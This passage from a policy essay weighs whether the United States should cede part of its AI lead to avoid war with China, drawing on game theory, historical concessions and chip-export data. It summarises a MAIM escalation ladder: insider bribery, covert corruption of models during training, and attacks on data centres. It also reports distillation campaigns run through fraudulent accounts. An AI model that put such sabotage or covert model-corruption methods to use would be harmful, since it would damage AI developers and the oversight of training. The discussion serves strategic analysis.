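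If that's right, letting China nearly catch up could change the source of the danger. China would have less reason to attack, but a later American government might want to stop it from catching up completely. The exercise on intervention that CNAS recommended suggests that some Americans are already thinking about this. A large concession would therefore also have to protect China while it was catching up, when it would be most exposed.

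A war between two nuclear powers could kill hundreds of millions of people, so even when the probability of war is low, reducing it slightly might be worth some sacrifice. But the finding counts against giving up a large part of the lead merely because China has a motive to attack. China would also need a plan it expected to work, and it would have to believe that attacking was worth the likely retaliation.

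### Whether rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think attacks are much more likely than this. They expect states to disable any rival AI project that threatens to give one country a monopoly on power. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and compare it to nuclear deterrence. They think this standoff already exists, because AI projects are easy to spy on and damage.

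They describe a series of increasingly aggressive steps. A state might begin with espionage, which can be as simple as exploiting an unknown flaw in researchers' phones or messaging software. It might then bribe or blackmail insiders, or quietly corrupt a model during training. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply through the internet, and eventually use missiles. Putting large data centres deep underground would offer some protection, but building them could take three to five times as long, a project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still be bribed or blackmailed.

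Suppose a rival is certain it would be exploited and would lose only 0.02 by carrying out sabotage. If the sabotage would stop the whole shift, the leader would have to give up 94% of the shift to remove the motive for attack. However, sabotage with so small a loss to the rival would probably only delay the leader. If it prevented just a tenth of the rival's expected loss from the shift, the required sacrifice would fall back to 43%, the same as for a completely effective attack with ten times the loss to the rival. The required sacrifice therefore depends on how much the rival would lose by attacking relative to how much of the shift the attack would stop.

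Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to keep their AI projects vulnerable, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. They cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences to preserve deterrence. Their proposal resembles pledging, because the leader keeps its most valuable assets where a rival can destroy them, but they don't conclude that the leader should give up its lead.

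Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, because an attack that is unlikely to work is less tempting. This protection deters an attack once it is in place, but building it might provoke one. A leader with invulnerable data centres could move towards dominance without fear of interference, so a rival may have reason to attack before the work is finished.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, are among the main critics of MAIM. Mazarr has since summarised their argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state might also race ahead in the hope that, before any attack came, it would be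 strong enough to block it. The critics fear that both sides would watch each other with near-paranoia, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr adds that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

Hendrycks has continued to defend the idea, and he and Adam Khoja have written a reply to its critics. *Superintelligence Strategy* already contains part of an answer, since most of the attacks it describes don't require missiles. Training a large model is unpredictable and often goes wrong, so a developer might not realise that someone had interfered. That makes secret sabotage more plausible than the critics' picture of hundreds of bombed data centres. But it doesn't answer their objection about intelligence, and deterrence works poorly if the leader can't tell an attack from a software fault.

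The two sides are partly talking about different events. China could very plausibly sabotage an American training run, but that would probably delay the United States by only weeks or months. A missile strike on American soil would be far worse and seems much less likely. The United States should therefore give up much less of its lead to prevent sabotage than to prevent a war, unless sabotage is likely to lead to one. Giving up three months of lead to avoid a two-month delay would make little sense.

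The threat of an attack could keep the peace if each side could see what the other was building. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* describes a model he developed with Alexandre Debs in which a state decides whether to invest in greater military power. In the model, war never occurs if the state's rival can see the decision perfectly, because the state knows that investing would provoke an attack and so doesn't invest. War becomes possible when the rival is unsure whether the state has invested. The result applies less well to AI, because private companies would keep building better models for commercial reasons even if Washington wanted no military advantage.

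*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also uses game theory and extends its model to dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and AI systems that nobody can control. Root finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation on limiting the spread of AGI. A rival that fears both the leader and the technology has more reason to negotiate, but it may also have more reason to sabotage a reckless project.

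### How Chinese leaders see the race

China's view of the race matters more than any of these models, but there is little public evidence about it. According to Mazarr, most reports on official thinking agree that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a moment of severe strategic disadvantage any time soon. They care about putting AI to use as well as having the best models, and they think open models could give China lasting global influence.

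This fits Chan's testimony about China's priorities and the scepticism about large language models that IAPS reported. If these accounts are right, Chinese leaders currently expect a small *D*, and the United States would gain little safety by giving up part of its lead now. A commenter on Delaney's essay expected most governments to doubt that a rival's superintelligence would come close to justifying an attack.

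However, Mazarr's account is second-hand and dates from February 2026. China's top leaders may also know or fear things that the country's experts don't discuss in public. The response of Chinese military researchers to DeepMind's success at Go suggests that a striking demonstration can change opinions quickly.

Relying on China's present calm would also be risky because a government that doesn't expect a shift in power won't negotiate about one, and it may come to expect one too late to negotiate. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about how large or near the danger is could increase the pressure on leaders to act early, but could also make them hesitate to take a huge risk.

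### What states did in similar situations

Past shifts in power offer some evidence, though none closely resembles a race to superintelligence. Chadefaux quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Because Taylor counted only wars and not the shifts that passed peacefully, his claim doesn't show how often a shift in power leads to war.

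*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* avoids this problem by comparing twelve power shifts between great powers from 1860 to 1945, some of which ended in war and some in peace. It attributes the difference to the declining state's military strategy. War was likely if that state planned to win quickly through rapid movement, but a state that expected a long war of attrition tended to let the shift happen. This suggests that China would be more likely to attack if it believed one quick strike could stop the American AI programme.

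The closest precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union did not try to end the monopoly by attacking. It had no means of destroying the American programme, and its large armies in Europe gave it another way to deter the United States while it built its own bomb. China has stronger protection today because it already has nuclear weapons.

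The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly either, though according to Hendrycks and colleagues, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. Washington had few bombs at first, would have faced a terrible war in Europe, and thought it had more time. Shortly before the first Soviet test in August 1949, American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date. A state leading in AI could be just as wrong about when its rival will catch up.

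In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but again held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In a similar situation, however, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then pursued a bomb through a larger secret programme. In Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm damaged equipment for enriching uranium, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed several nuclear sites.

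In the cases where states did attack, the attacker was much stronger in the relevant weapons and its target had no nuclear deterrent. This supports RAND's finding that states are more likely to use force to keep an advantage than to prevent someone else from gaining one. It should also somewhat reassure a leading state worried about China, which would be attacking a better-armed country. But weaker states sometimes attack stronger ones, as Japan did in 1941 after an American oil embargo convinced its leaders that their position would only get worse. Current US restrictions on China's supply of advanced chips could lead China to a similar conclusion, although it depends far less on those chips than Japan did on oil.

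A covert attack is also easier to imagine than an invasion. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them against airfields, even though Russia has nuclear weapons. The two countries were already at war, so the case doesn't show that China would risk starting one. But it does suggest that a nuclear deterrent gives limited protection to an individual building such as a data centre.

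### What would settle the question

Much of the disagreement is about whether better AI would produce a military advantage that a nuclear-armed rival couldn't counter. If China's submarines and mobile missiles are still hard to find after several more generations of models, Fearon's view will look stronger. If AI makes them much easier to track, China will have more to lose, and an American promise of restraint will need stronger backing to be credible.

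Evidence of what China's leaders believe would be at least as valuable. Public statements are easy to fake, so Washington could learn more from actions that would be expensive or risky to fake. If China hurried to disperse its nuclear forces or prepared units to attack American data centres, that would suggest it expected a dangerous shift in power, and its leaders would be harder to reassure with words alone. If China kept spending mainly on factories and cheap models, a large concession would look premature.

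More openness would help both sides judge the risk, but Delaney warns that a country might become more worried after learning how advanced its rival's AI was. The United States would do better to share information about its capabilities together with evidence of how it intends to use them.

The effect of an attack is easier to study because Washington can do it without China's help. Washington and American AI companies could work out how long the companies would need to recover from losing their largest data centres or from a corrupted training run. If they could recover within a few weeks, China would gain very little from an attack, and the United States would have little reason to give up months of its lead to prevent one.

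## Whether giving up an advantage wins a rival's acquiescence

The calculations so far assume that a rival values a concession correctly and acquiesces once it is large enough. But a rival might dismiss the concession as a trick, or as something the leader would have done anyway. Theory offers some guidance on when concessions work, and a few governments have made them to adversaries.

### How a concession can show good faith

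Two states that want only to be safe can still become enemies, because each arms out of fear and so frightens the other. This is the security dilemma. Scholars called offensive realists think states can't escape it, since they must assume the worst about one another. Kydd (2000) argued that they sometimes can, by sending signals risky enough to convince others that they are trustworthy. This works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

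*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes Kydd's model as a game with two rounds. In each round, two states simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 0 if both defect, and a state that cooperates while the other defects gets −1. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from defecting while the other cooperates, and a hostile state gets the reverse. Each state knows its own type and thinks the other is benign with probability *t*, which Kydd calls trust. The first-round payoffs are multiplied by α, so a small α represents a small early concession.

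Suppose that benign states cooperate in the first round. A hostile state can exploit them at once, which earns it 2α*t* on average, but then nobody trusts it in the second round. Or it can pretend to be benign, which earns it α(2*t* − 1) in the first round and 2*t* in the second. It gives up pretending if

α ≥ 2*t*.

A benign state risks being exploited in the first round but hopes to find a partner for the second. If trust is below one half, it is willing to cooperate as long as

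α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

Between these limits benign states cooperate and hostile ones don't, so the first round shows each side what the other is.

| Trust on each side | Smallest concession that works | Largest concession a benign state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |

Some size of concession always works, which is why Kydd thinks that states seeking only security can reassure each other however little they trust each other at first. But the range of sizes that work becomes very narrow when trust is low. If each side thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is benign, the concession has to be worth between 20% and 25% of what will be at stake later. A hostile state would willingly make a smaller one to appear benign, and a benign state would be afraid to make a larger one.

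A leader that expects total dominance is in a different position. Suppose that dominance raises a hostile state's gain from exploitation in the second round from 2 to *G*. Pretending is now worth more, so the smallest concession that works rises to *Gt*. The largest concession that a benign state will risk stays the same, because a benign state has no use for the bigger prize. No concession works at all if

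*G* > 2/(1 − 2*t*).

This happens once dominance has more than tripled the gain from exploitation if trust is one third, or raised it by just over a quarter if trust is 10%. That fits Patell and Guest's finding that a leader can't prove its restraint through sunk costs if it expects a decisive strategic advantage.

A concession can still reassure by leaving the leader less able to exploit the rival. Scrapping a weapon, for example, makes the rival safer even if the leader's motives are bad. This effect matters more as the leader nears dominance, because evidence about its present intentions becomes less useful.

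### Why honest leaders find it hard to reassure

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why reassurance is harder than making a threat believable. A state that is gaining power has reason to behave well until it is strong, whatever it intends to do afterwards. In the early 2000s China mostly cooperated with American-led institutions, but some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have done the same to avoid provoking opposition while it was weak. With AI the roles could be reversed, and China could say the same of any restraint the United States showed before it became dominant.

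An honest state also gives something up when it reassures a rival. It loses nothing by staking its reputation on a threat it means to carry out, but disarming to calm one rival leaves it weaker against all the others. Honest states therefore tend to offer less than they should, and small offers are easy to fake.

Yoder adds that the rival may not know why the leader made a concession. If the United States slowed its AI companies because it feared losing control of their systems, China would learn that Washington was afraid of the technology, but rather little about how Washington would treat China once the technology was safe. A slowdown that the leader wanted anyway is thus weak evidence of good intentions, though it might still be a good policy.

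Yoder and Haynes tested whether people behave as Kydd's model predicts by having 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, play the game for money. Players met a new random partner each time. The researchers set trust at a third, a half or two thirds, and α at six levels from 0.2 to 2. After the first round, players guessed whether their partner was benign.

Kydd's mechanism did operate. At the lowest stakes, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperation revealed little. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85% of them, but few players dared to cooperate. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were in between.

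However, the players cooperated much less than the model predicts. When trust was low, 60 to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at middling stakes. The players had been told the exact payoffs and odds, which no government knows. Real negotiators have more experience and can talk to each other, so they might do better, but the experiment is a reason to expect a well-chosen concession to fail fairly often.

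### Scrapping battleships in 1921

Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the Washington naval conference in November 1921 by naming the American warships he was prepared to scrap. They were 30 battleships and battlecruisers, totaling about 846,000 tons. The United States had already spent more than $330 million on the 15 that were still under construction. In return, Hughes asked Britain to scrap 19 ships and Japan 17, and proposed that all three countries stop building such ships for ten years.

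This sacrifice was smaller than it looked. The ships under construction would have given the United States the strongest battle fleet in the world, but Congress was reluctant to pay to finish them. Hughes also made the whole offer conditional on the others destroying ships too.

Japan's delegates wanted 70% of the American tonnage, which their naval planners thought was the least they needed to defend home waters. They settled for 60%. In exchange, Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu*, and the United States promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam. The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000.

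The promise about fortifications probably reassured Japan more than the number of ships scrapped. Without strong bases in the western Pacific, the American fleet would have found it very hard to fight near Japan, so Japan could accept a smaller navy and still feel fairly safe. This is encouraging for a leader that wants to cap its lead rather than give it up.

But Japan had other reasons to agree. Its navy took up roughly a third of the national budget, and its chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, believed that Japan could not win a building race with the United States. American codebreakers, who were reading Japan's telegrams, learned during the talks that Tokyo would accept 60% if it had to. Hughes might therefore have got a similar treaty by offering somewhat less.

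The race in battleships stopped for more than a decade, though all three navies kept competing in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio from the start. As they gained influence, Japan turned against the treaty and left its limits at the end of 1936. The settlement restrained competition in one kind of weapon for about 15 years, which would be a long time in AI.

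### The promise to disarm last in 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, offered to give them up. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, starting with the uranium mines. It could inspect any country, and no great power could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation.

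The problem was the order of the steps. The United States would keep its monopoly until the system of control was working, and only then stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its knowledge. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory and give up its own atomic programme before that. The eventual American sacrifice would have been very large, but the United States gave up nothing in advance. It even tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

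Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that all countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out the controls later. The United States would then have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

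Baruch's offer resembles the promise to share AI after winning more closely than the other three cases. It shows how such a promise looks to a rival that must expose itself first. It is weaker evidence that an earlier sacrifice would have worked. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and his spies were already sending him details of the American design. He would quite possibly have taken any concession and built the bomb anyway. A more generous offer would also have been difficult because Congress barred the sharing of atomic secrets the same summer Baruch made his offer.

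The failure of the talks also didn't lead to a preventive attack. A rejected offer may lead to a long race instead of a war.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence in 1986

At Reykjavik in October 1986, President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish most or all of their long-range nuclear weapons. The obstacle was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Gorbachev wanted to confine research on it to the laboratory for ten years. He feared that even an imperfect shield would let the United States strike first and then block a weakened retaliation.

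Reagan answered by promising to share the shield with the Soviet Union once it worked. He said neither side would then need to fear the other's missiles. He seems to have been sincere, but the shield did not exist, so the United States gave up nothing at the time by making the offer, and a later president would have had to honour it.

Gorbachev told Reagan that he couldn't take the offer to share missile defense technology seriously, because the Americans were unwilling to share even oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery. His objection applies equally to AI. A government that stops its rival from buying chips will have trouble convincing that rival it will later share something far more valuable.

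The meeting ended without an agreement, yet relations soon improved. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that limits on the shield come before a deal on medium-range missiles, and that December the two countries signed the treaty that abolished them. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, credits the trust that had grown between the two leaders. Another reason was that some Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, argued that the shield would be easy to overcome, so the Soviet Union could worry less about it.

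Trust between the leaders may well have mattered, but Reagan did not create it by giving up his missile shield. The Soviet Union relaxed without getting the limits it had asked for or the technology he had promised to share. That supports the view that a rival's fear of dominance can fade without the leading state giving anything up, if the expected advantage starts to look unrealistic.

### Gorbachev's troop cuts in 1988

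In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev announced military cuts and asked for nothing in return. The Soviet Union would reduce its armed forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, within two years. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. It would cut its forces in Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union by 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft.

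These forces were the Soviet Union's main military advantage over the West. The cuts also included bridging equipment and assault troops, which an army needs to advance quickly. Western governments could watch the divisions leave, and sending them back would have been slow and obvious. The cuts therefore made a surprise attack on Western Europe harder, whatever Gorbachev intended.

The United States was slow to respond. President George H. W. Bush took office six weeks later and ordered a long review of policy towards the Soviet Union. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said publicly that the Cold War was not over, and he suspected Gorbachev of trying to divide the Western alliance. In May 1989 Bush proposed that each superpower limit its troops in Europe to 275,000. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty that limited their tanks, artillery and aircraft on the continent.

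Kydd uses Gorbachev's strategy to illustrate his theory, and the case fits fairly well, but the troop cuts came alongside other major changes in Soviet policy. The Soviet Union finished withdrawing from Afghanistan in February 1989 and did not intervene that autumn when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. Letting those governments fall was a far greater sacrifice than the troop cuts, and American officials could no longer doubt that Soviet policy had changed.

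It is also unclear how much the Soviet Union sacrificed by cutting its army. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have built dozens of models of how ideas changed Soviet policy but paid little attention to the economic pressure on Moscow. If the Soviet Union could no longer afford its army, the cuts were a smaller sacrifice and weaker evidence of Gorbachev's intentions, though they still removed the tanks.

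The size of a cut alone doesn't explain whether the other side believes it. In 1956 the Soviet Union announced a reduction of 1.2 million troops, more than twice the cut Gorbachev announced in 1988. Bowen (*Getting Your Message Across*, 2021) concludes from American archives that officials in Washington misjudged the 1956 signal but correctly judged the cuts announced in 1960 and 1988. He thinks they looked at whether the Soviet leader had put his own position at risk by opposing powerful groups at home, such as the army.

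By that standard, a president who gave up part of the AI lead against the wishes of the Pentagon and the AI companies would be more convincing than one who gave up something neither wanted. But their opposition would also make it easier for the next president to reverse the concession.

### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Given up before the rival agreed | Hard to reverse and easy to see | What the rival did |
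|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1921–22 | Nothing | Yes, once the ships were scrapped | Accepted a smaller navy until 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Nothing | No, because it was a promise | Refused, and built its own bomb |
| Missile defence, 1986 | Nothing | No, because it was a promise | Rejected the offer |
| Troop cuts, 1988 | 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks | Mostly | Offered mutual cuts five months later |

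Both times a leader promised to share or disarm once it had what it wanted, the promise failed. Both concessions that involved destroying or withdrawing weapons led to cooperation. This is what we would expect if rivals pay attention to what a state can still do to them and give little weight to what it says it will do later.

Only Gorbachev made his sacrifice in advance, though. Hughes got his agreement by having all sides disarm together. This suggests that the United States may not have to give up some of its AI lead first if China can see and match each step. Battleships are much easier to count than AI models, so matching steps would depend on inspections that neither country has yet.

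The cases also don't show how much a state must give up to win a rival's acquiescence. Both Hughes's first proposal and the final treaty allowed the United States more battleships than Japan, and it is hard to say how many the United States could have kept without losing Japan's agreement. Gorbachev's reductions came with so many other changes that nobody can tell what cutting half as many tanks would have achieved.

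Two successes in four cases are weak evidence for a 50% chance of success. The sample is very small, and it consists of famous cases. Offers that a rival ignored tend to be less well known, so successes may be overrepresented. Three of the four cases also involve the same two countries, and two involve the same Soviet leader.

None of the four rivals faced a state that might soon become invulnerable to it, either. The Soviet Union came closest to that position in 1946, and its case was the clearest failure. So the successes may be weak evidence about the last stage before dominance and better evidence about the years before it, when both sides still expect to need each other.

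### Whether people believe a powerful state's assurances

Experiments can separate causes that occur together in historical cases. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro had about 1,000 Americans imagine advising their government in a crisis. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the islands that Japan calls the Senkakus, and says it wants peaceful relations afterwards. Some people read that China was militarily stronger in the region, and others that the United States was. Some also read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

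When China was stronger, people found its threats more believable, but their faith that it would leave American forces alone after getting the islands was 0.18 points lower on a five-point scale. A record of keeping the deal with Vietnam raised that faith by 0.34 points and made people about 13% less willing to resist the demand.

In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly finds the same dilemma in real attempts to stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. He argues that targets often refuse to give in because they expect to be punished even if they comply. The United States arguably broke its word to Libya in this way. Cebul and colleagues note that before dismantling his nuclear programme in 2003, Muammar Gaddafi sought and received assurances that Washington would not press for regime change. The United States intervened against him in 2011.

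The results suggest that a leader can offset some of the distrust its power creates by building a record of restraint, and that it should start early because a record takes years to build. But the effects were small, and regional military superiority is a much smaller advantage than a decisive strategic one. The version without a good record also described China as behaving aggressively towards Vietnam, so people may have been reacting to the aggression as much as to the broken deal.

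A leading state might also make its assurances more believable if its own voters or its allies would punish it for breaking them. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei as evidence that this can work. Yoder is more doubtful, because other experiments have found that voters punish broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. Such punishment would reassure China only if people there expected it. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, a survey experiment with 1,404 Americans, found that people do recognise when a foreign leader would suffer politically at home for backing down. It dealt with threats, however, and people may be less ready to believe that foreign voters would defend a promise made to an enemy.

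Almost all of this evidence comes from the American public and students. Chinese officials know more, have more to lose and have their own memories of American promises. They could react more or less strongly, and perhaps in the opposite direction.

### What Beijing says it wants

China's public position on AI cooperation is mainly about access and equal status. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes technological monopolies and the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains, a clear reference to American export controls. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters.

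Beijing has taken the same line in talks with Washington. At the two governments' first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was useful, but neither country had to give up anything it wanted to keep.

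Taken at face value, these statements mean that China wants a share of power and would value chips and a say over the rules more than a share of American profits. They may not reflect its real priorities, because China addresses much of this language to poorer countries whose support it wants, and governments often demand in public what they don't expect to get. China also doesn't specify in these statements what it would do in return. A promise to accept inspections or not to race would be worth much more to the United States than a promise of friendlier relations.

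In July 2025 the United States let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, after blocking them in April. Within weeks Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain possible security flaws in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. The United States had commercial motives and was only restoring what it had recently taken away, so this was a poor test of whether concessions reassure a rival. Still, it shows that a rival may refuse a transfer to avoid depending on the leader or to protect its own industry.

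The AI dialogue that the two countries announced in September 2026 is also a weak test, because neither side gave up any capability for the hotline that came with it. The dialogue could become more informative if each side used it to say which concession it would value and what it would do in exchange.

### What evidence would help

Researchers could test the problem of dominance quite cheaply by repeating Yoder and Haynes's experiment with a much larger second-round prize for hostile players, to see whether early concessions stop working as quickly as the calculation above suggests. They could also let players give up some of their ability to exploit the other player, and compare the effect with that of simply paying a cost. Repeating the surveys in China, ideally with officials or military officers, would show whether the American results hold there.

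Governments could learn more by making a small concession that China can check and asking for a specific response. For example, the United States could let Chinese inspectors verify a temporary limit on training at one large data centre, in return for the same access in China. If China agreed and kept to the terms, a larger exchange would look more promising. If China accepted the access but delayed giving it in return, Washington would have learned this after giving up little.

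## Whether a rival would exploit the concession

A rival that accepts a concession may still use it against the leader. It could use the capability it receives to catch up and then race, or use what its inspectors see to steal and sabotage. It could also conclude that pressure works and ask for more. These dangers are a large part of the case for keeping the whole lead.

### What American chips add to China's strength

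Analysts have measured chip sales better than any other kind of transfer. The United States allowed these sales mainly for commercial reasons, not to make a promise credible, but the chips are equally useful to China whatever the reason for the sale.

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen argues that no American policy would persuade China to stop trying to replace American technology. He asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine the United States selling China as many nuclear submarines as it wanted. China would buy them, copy the technology as fast as it could and keep funding its own shipyards, because it would never expect the sales to last. He thinks China would treat chips the same way. If he is right, a transfer makes the rival stronger without making it dependent or friendly.

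In 2025 the best AI chip that Washington let Nvidia sell to China was the H20. That December, President Trump said he would also allow the H200, which is about six times as powerful. A January 2026 rule let companies apply for licences case by case, and a 25% tariff gave the US government a share of the proceeds. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

The rule capped sales of each chip to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) worked out what that meant. Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, and its competitor AMD had sold chips with the computing power of another 97,000. About 85% had gone to American customers, so China could buy

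(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 890,000.

Far fewer chips reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026) reports that in January the Chinese authorities allowed three companies to buy more than 400,000. But Chinese customs officers reportedly told import agents that the chips could not enter the country. In July an American official told Congress that exports had been "minimal". AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by November several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia then stopped shipping without explaining why.

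As a rough check, Nvidia's accounts show that it sold China $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 H200s, or a tenth of the cap. The chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, so Nvidia has presumably not counted most of them as sales.

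Two estimates show how much such sales could narrow the gap. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the American advantage in computing power produced in 2026 would be 21 to 49 times. The higher figure applies if American developers can make full use of a less precise number format that Blackwell chips support and Hopper chips don't. CNAS estimated that China's own factories would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. The last column of the table assumes that each halving of the advantage shortens the lead by about three months, the rate implied by ChinaTalk's figure of 13 months for a 16-fold advantage.

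| H200s sold to China | China's new compute, in H200s | American advantage | Lead lost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 390,000 | 21 to 49 times | None |
| 89,000 (estimated sales, autumn 2026) | 479,000 | 17 to 40 times | 1 month |
| 890,000 (the cap) | 1.28 million | 6 to 15 times | 5 to 6 months |
| 3 million | 3.39 million | 2 to 6 times | 10 months |

The losses in months are upper limits because China also has older, smuggled and rented chips, so a sale increases its total supply by a smaller percentage than its new supply. The table also leaves out any American production lost to the sales. The Institute for Progress accounts for both lost production and smuggling, and finds that unlimited H200 sales would cut the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

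The result depends heavily on how many chips China can make for itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) calculates that 3 million H200s would equal about 9% of Nvidia's output of computing power in 2026, so the total is equivalent to about 33 million H200s. It estimates Huawei's output at just under 3% of Nvidia's, equivalent to nearly 1 million H200s. With that much production of its own, China would gain about three months from sales at the cap, instead of five or six.

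All three organisations argue for strict export controls. A low estimate of Chinese production supports their case by making the controls look effective and any sale look dangerous. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and it advertises Blackwell chips as 30 times better than the H200 at running AI models, which makes the H200 sound harmless to sell. The Institute for Progress replies that this compares Blackwell at its best with the H200 at its worst, and that Blackwell's advantage in training is only about 1.5 times for the same money.

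Chip sales can also reduce the leader's own compute. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that every 100,000 new H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 Blackwell chips, because both need the same scarce memory. The United States would then lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. This estimate doesn't apply to the roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia already had in stock, which few American customers seemed to want.

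Allen's prediction has been half right so far. China kept building up its own chip industry, but it turned away most of the chips it could have bought. The sales therefore did little damage, though they also seem to have won the United States nothing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Trump appeared to have got no concession from China in return. Beijing could still let in the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, and some people in China argue for buying the best chips available to speed up the country's AI.

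A promise to use the chips only for civilian purposes would offer little assurance. CNAS points out that a Chinese buyer can pass chips to someone else or let the armed forces use them remotely. It also cites a study finding that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms with no declared state ownership.

### Training on the leader's models

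Chinese developers also learn from American models without any concession from Washington. Chan told Congress that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented distillation campaigns run through networks of accounts that hide their operators. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this accusation, so independent confirmation would be useful.

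It is less clear how much distillation helps. The Institute for Progress thinks it halves the lead that American compute should produce, but Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only so much and that Chinese developers have made real advances of their own.

Some benefit-sharing is riskier than it looks. If the United States hosted a model and gave China monitored access to it, China could train its own models on the answers. Monitoring might catch millions of suspicious requests, but it would be less likely to catch a government that spread its requests across many ordinary users.

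### Concessions that are harder to exploit

The leader can slow down instead of transferring anything. If the United States paused for three months, China would gain only what its own developers achieved in that time, and the loss would stop growing when the pause ended. Transferred chips could help China for longer, because chips have typically been used to train leading models for about four years. China could still exploit a pause by developing AI as fast as possible, but the United States could respond with its full capability.

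The leader can choose to transfer things that add little to the rival's strength. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes selling only chips that match what Chinese companies can already produce in commercial quantities. China would get more chips but not better ones, and the article also favours limiting the quantity. A single sale also matters less over time. If American compute keeps tripling every year, as CNAS says it roughly has, a fixed number of chips will be a ninth as large relative to the American total after two years.

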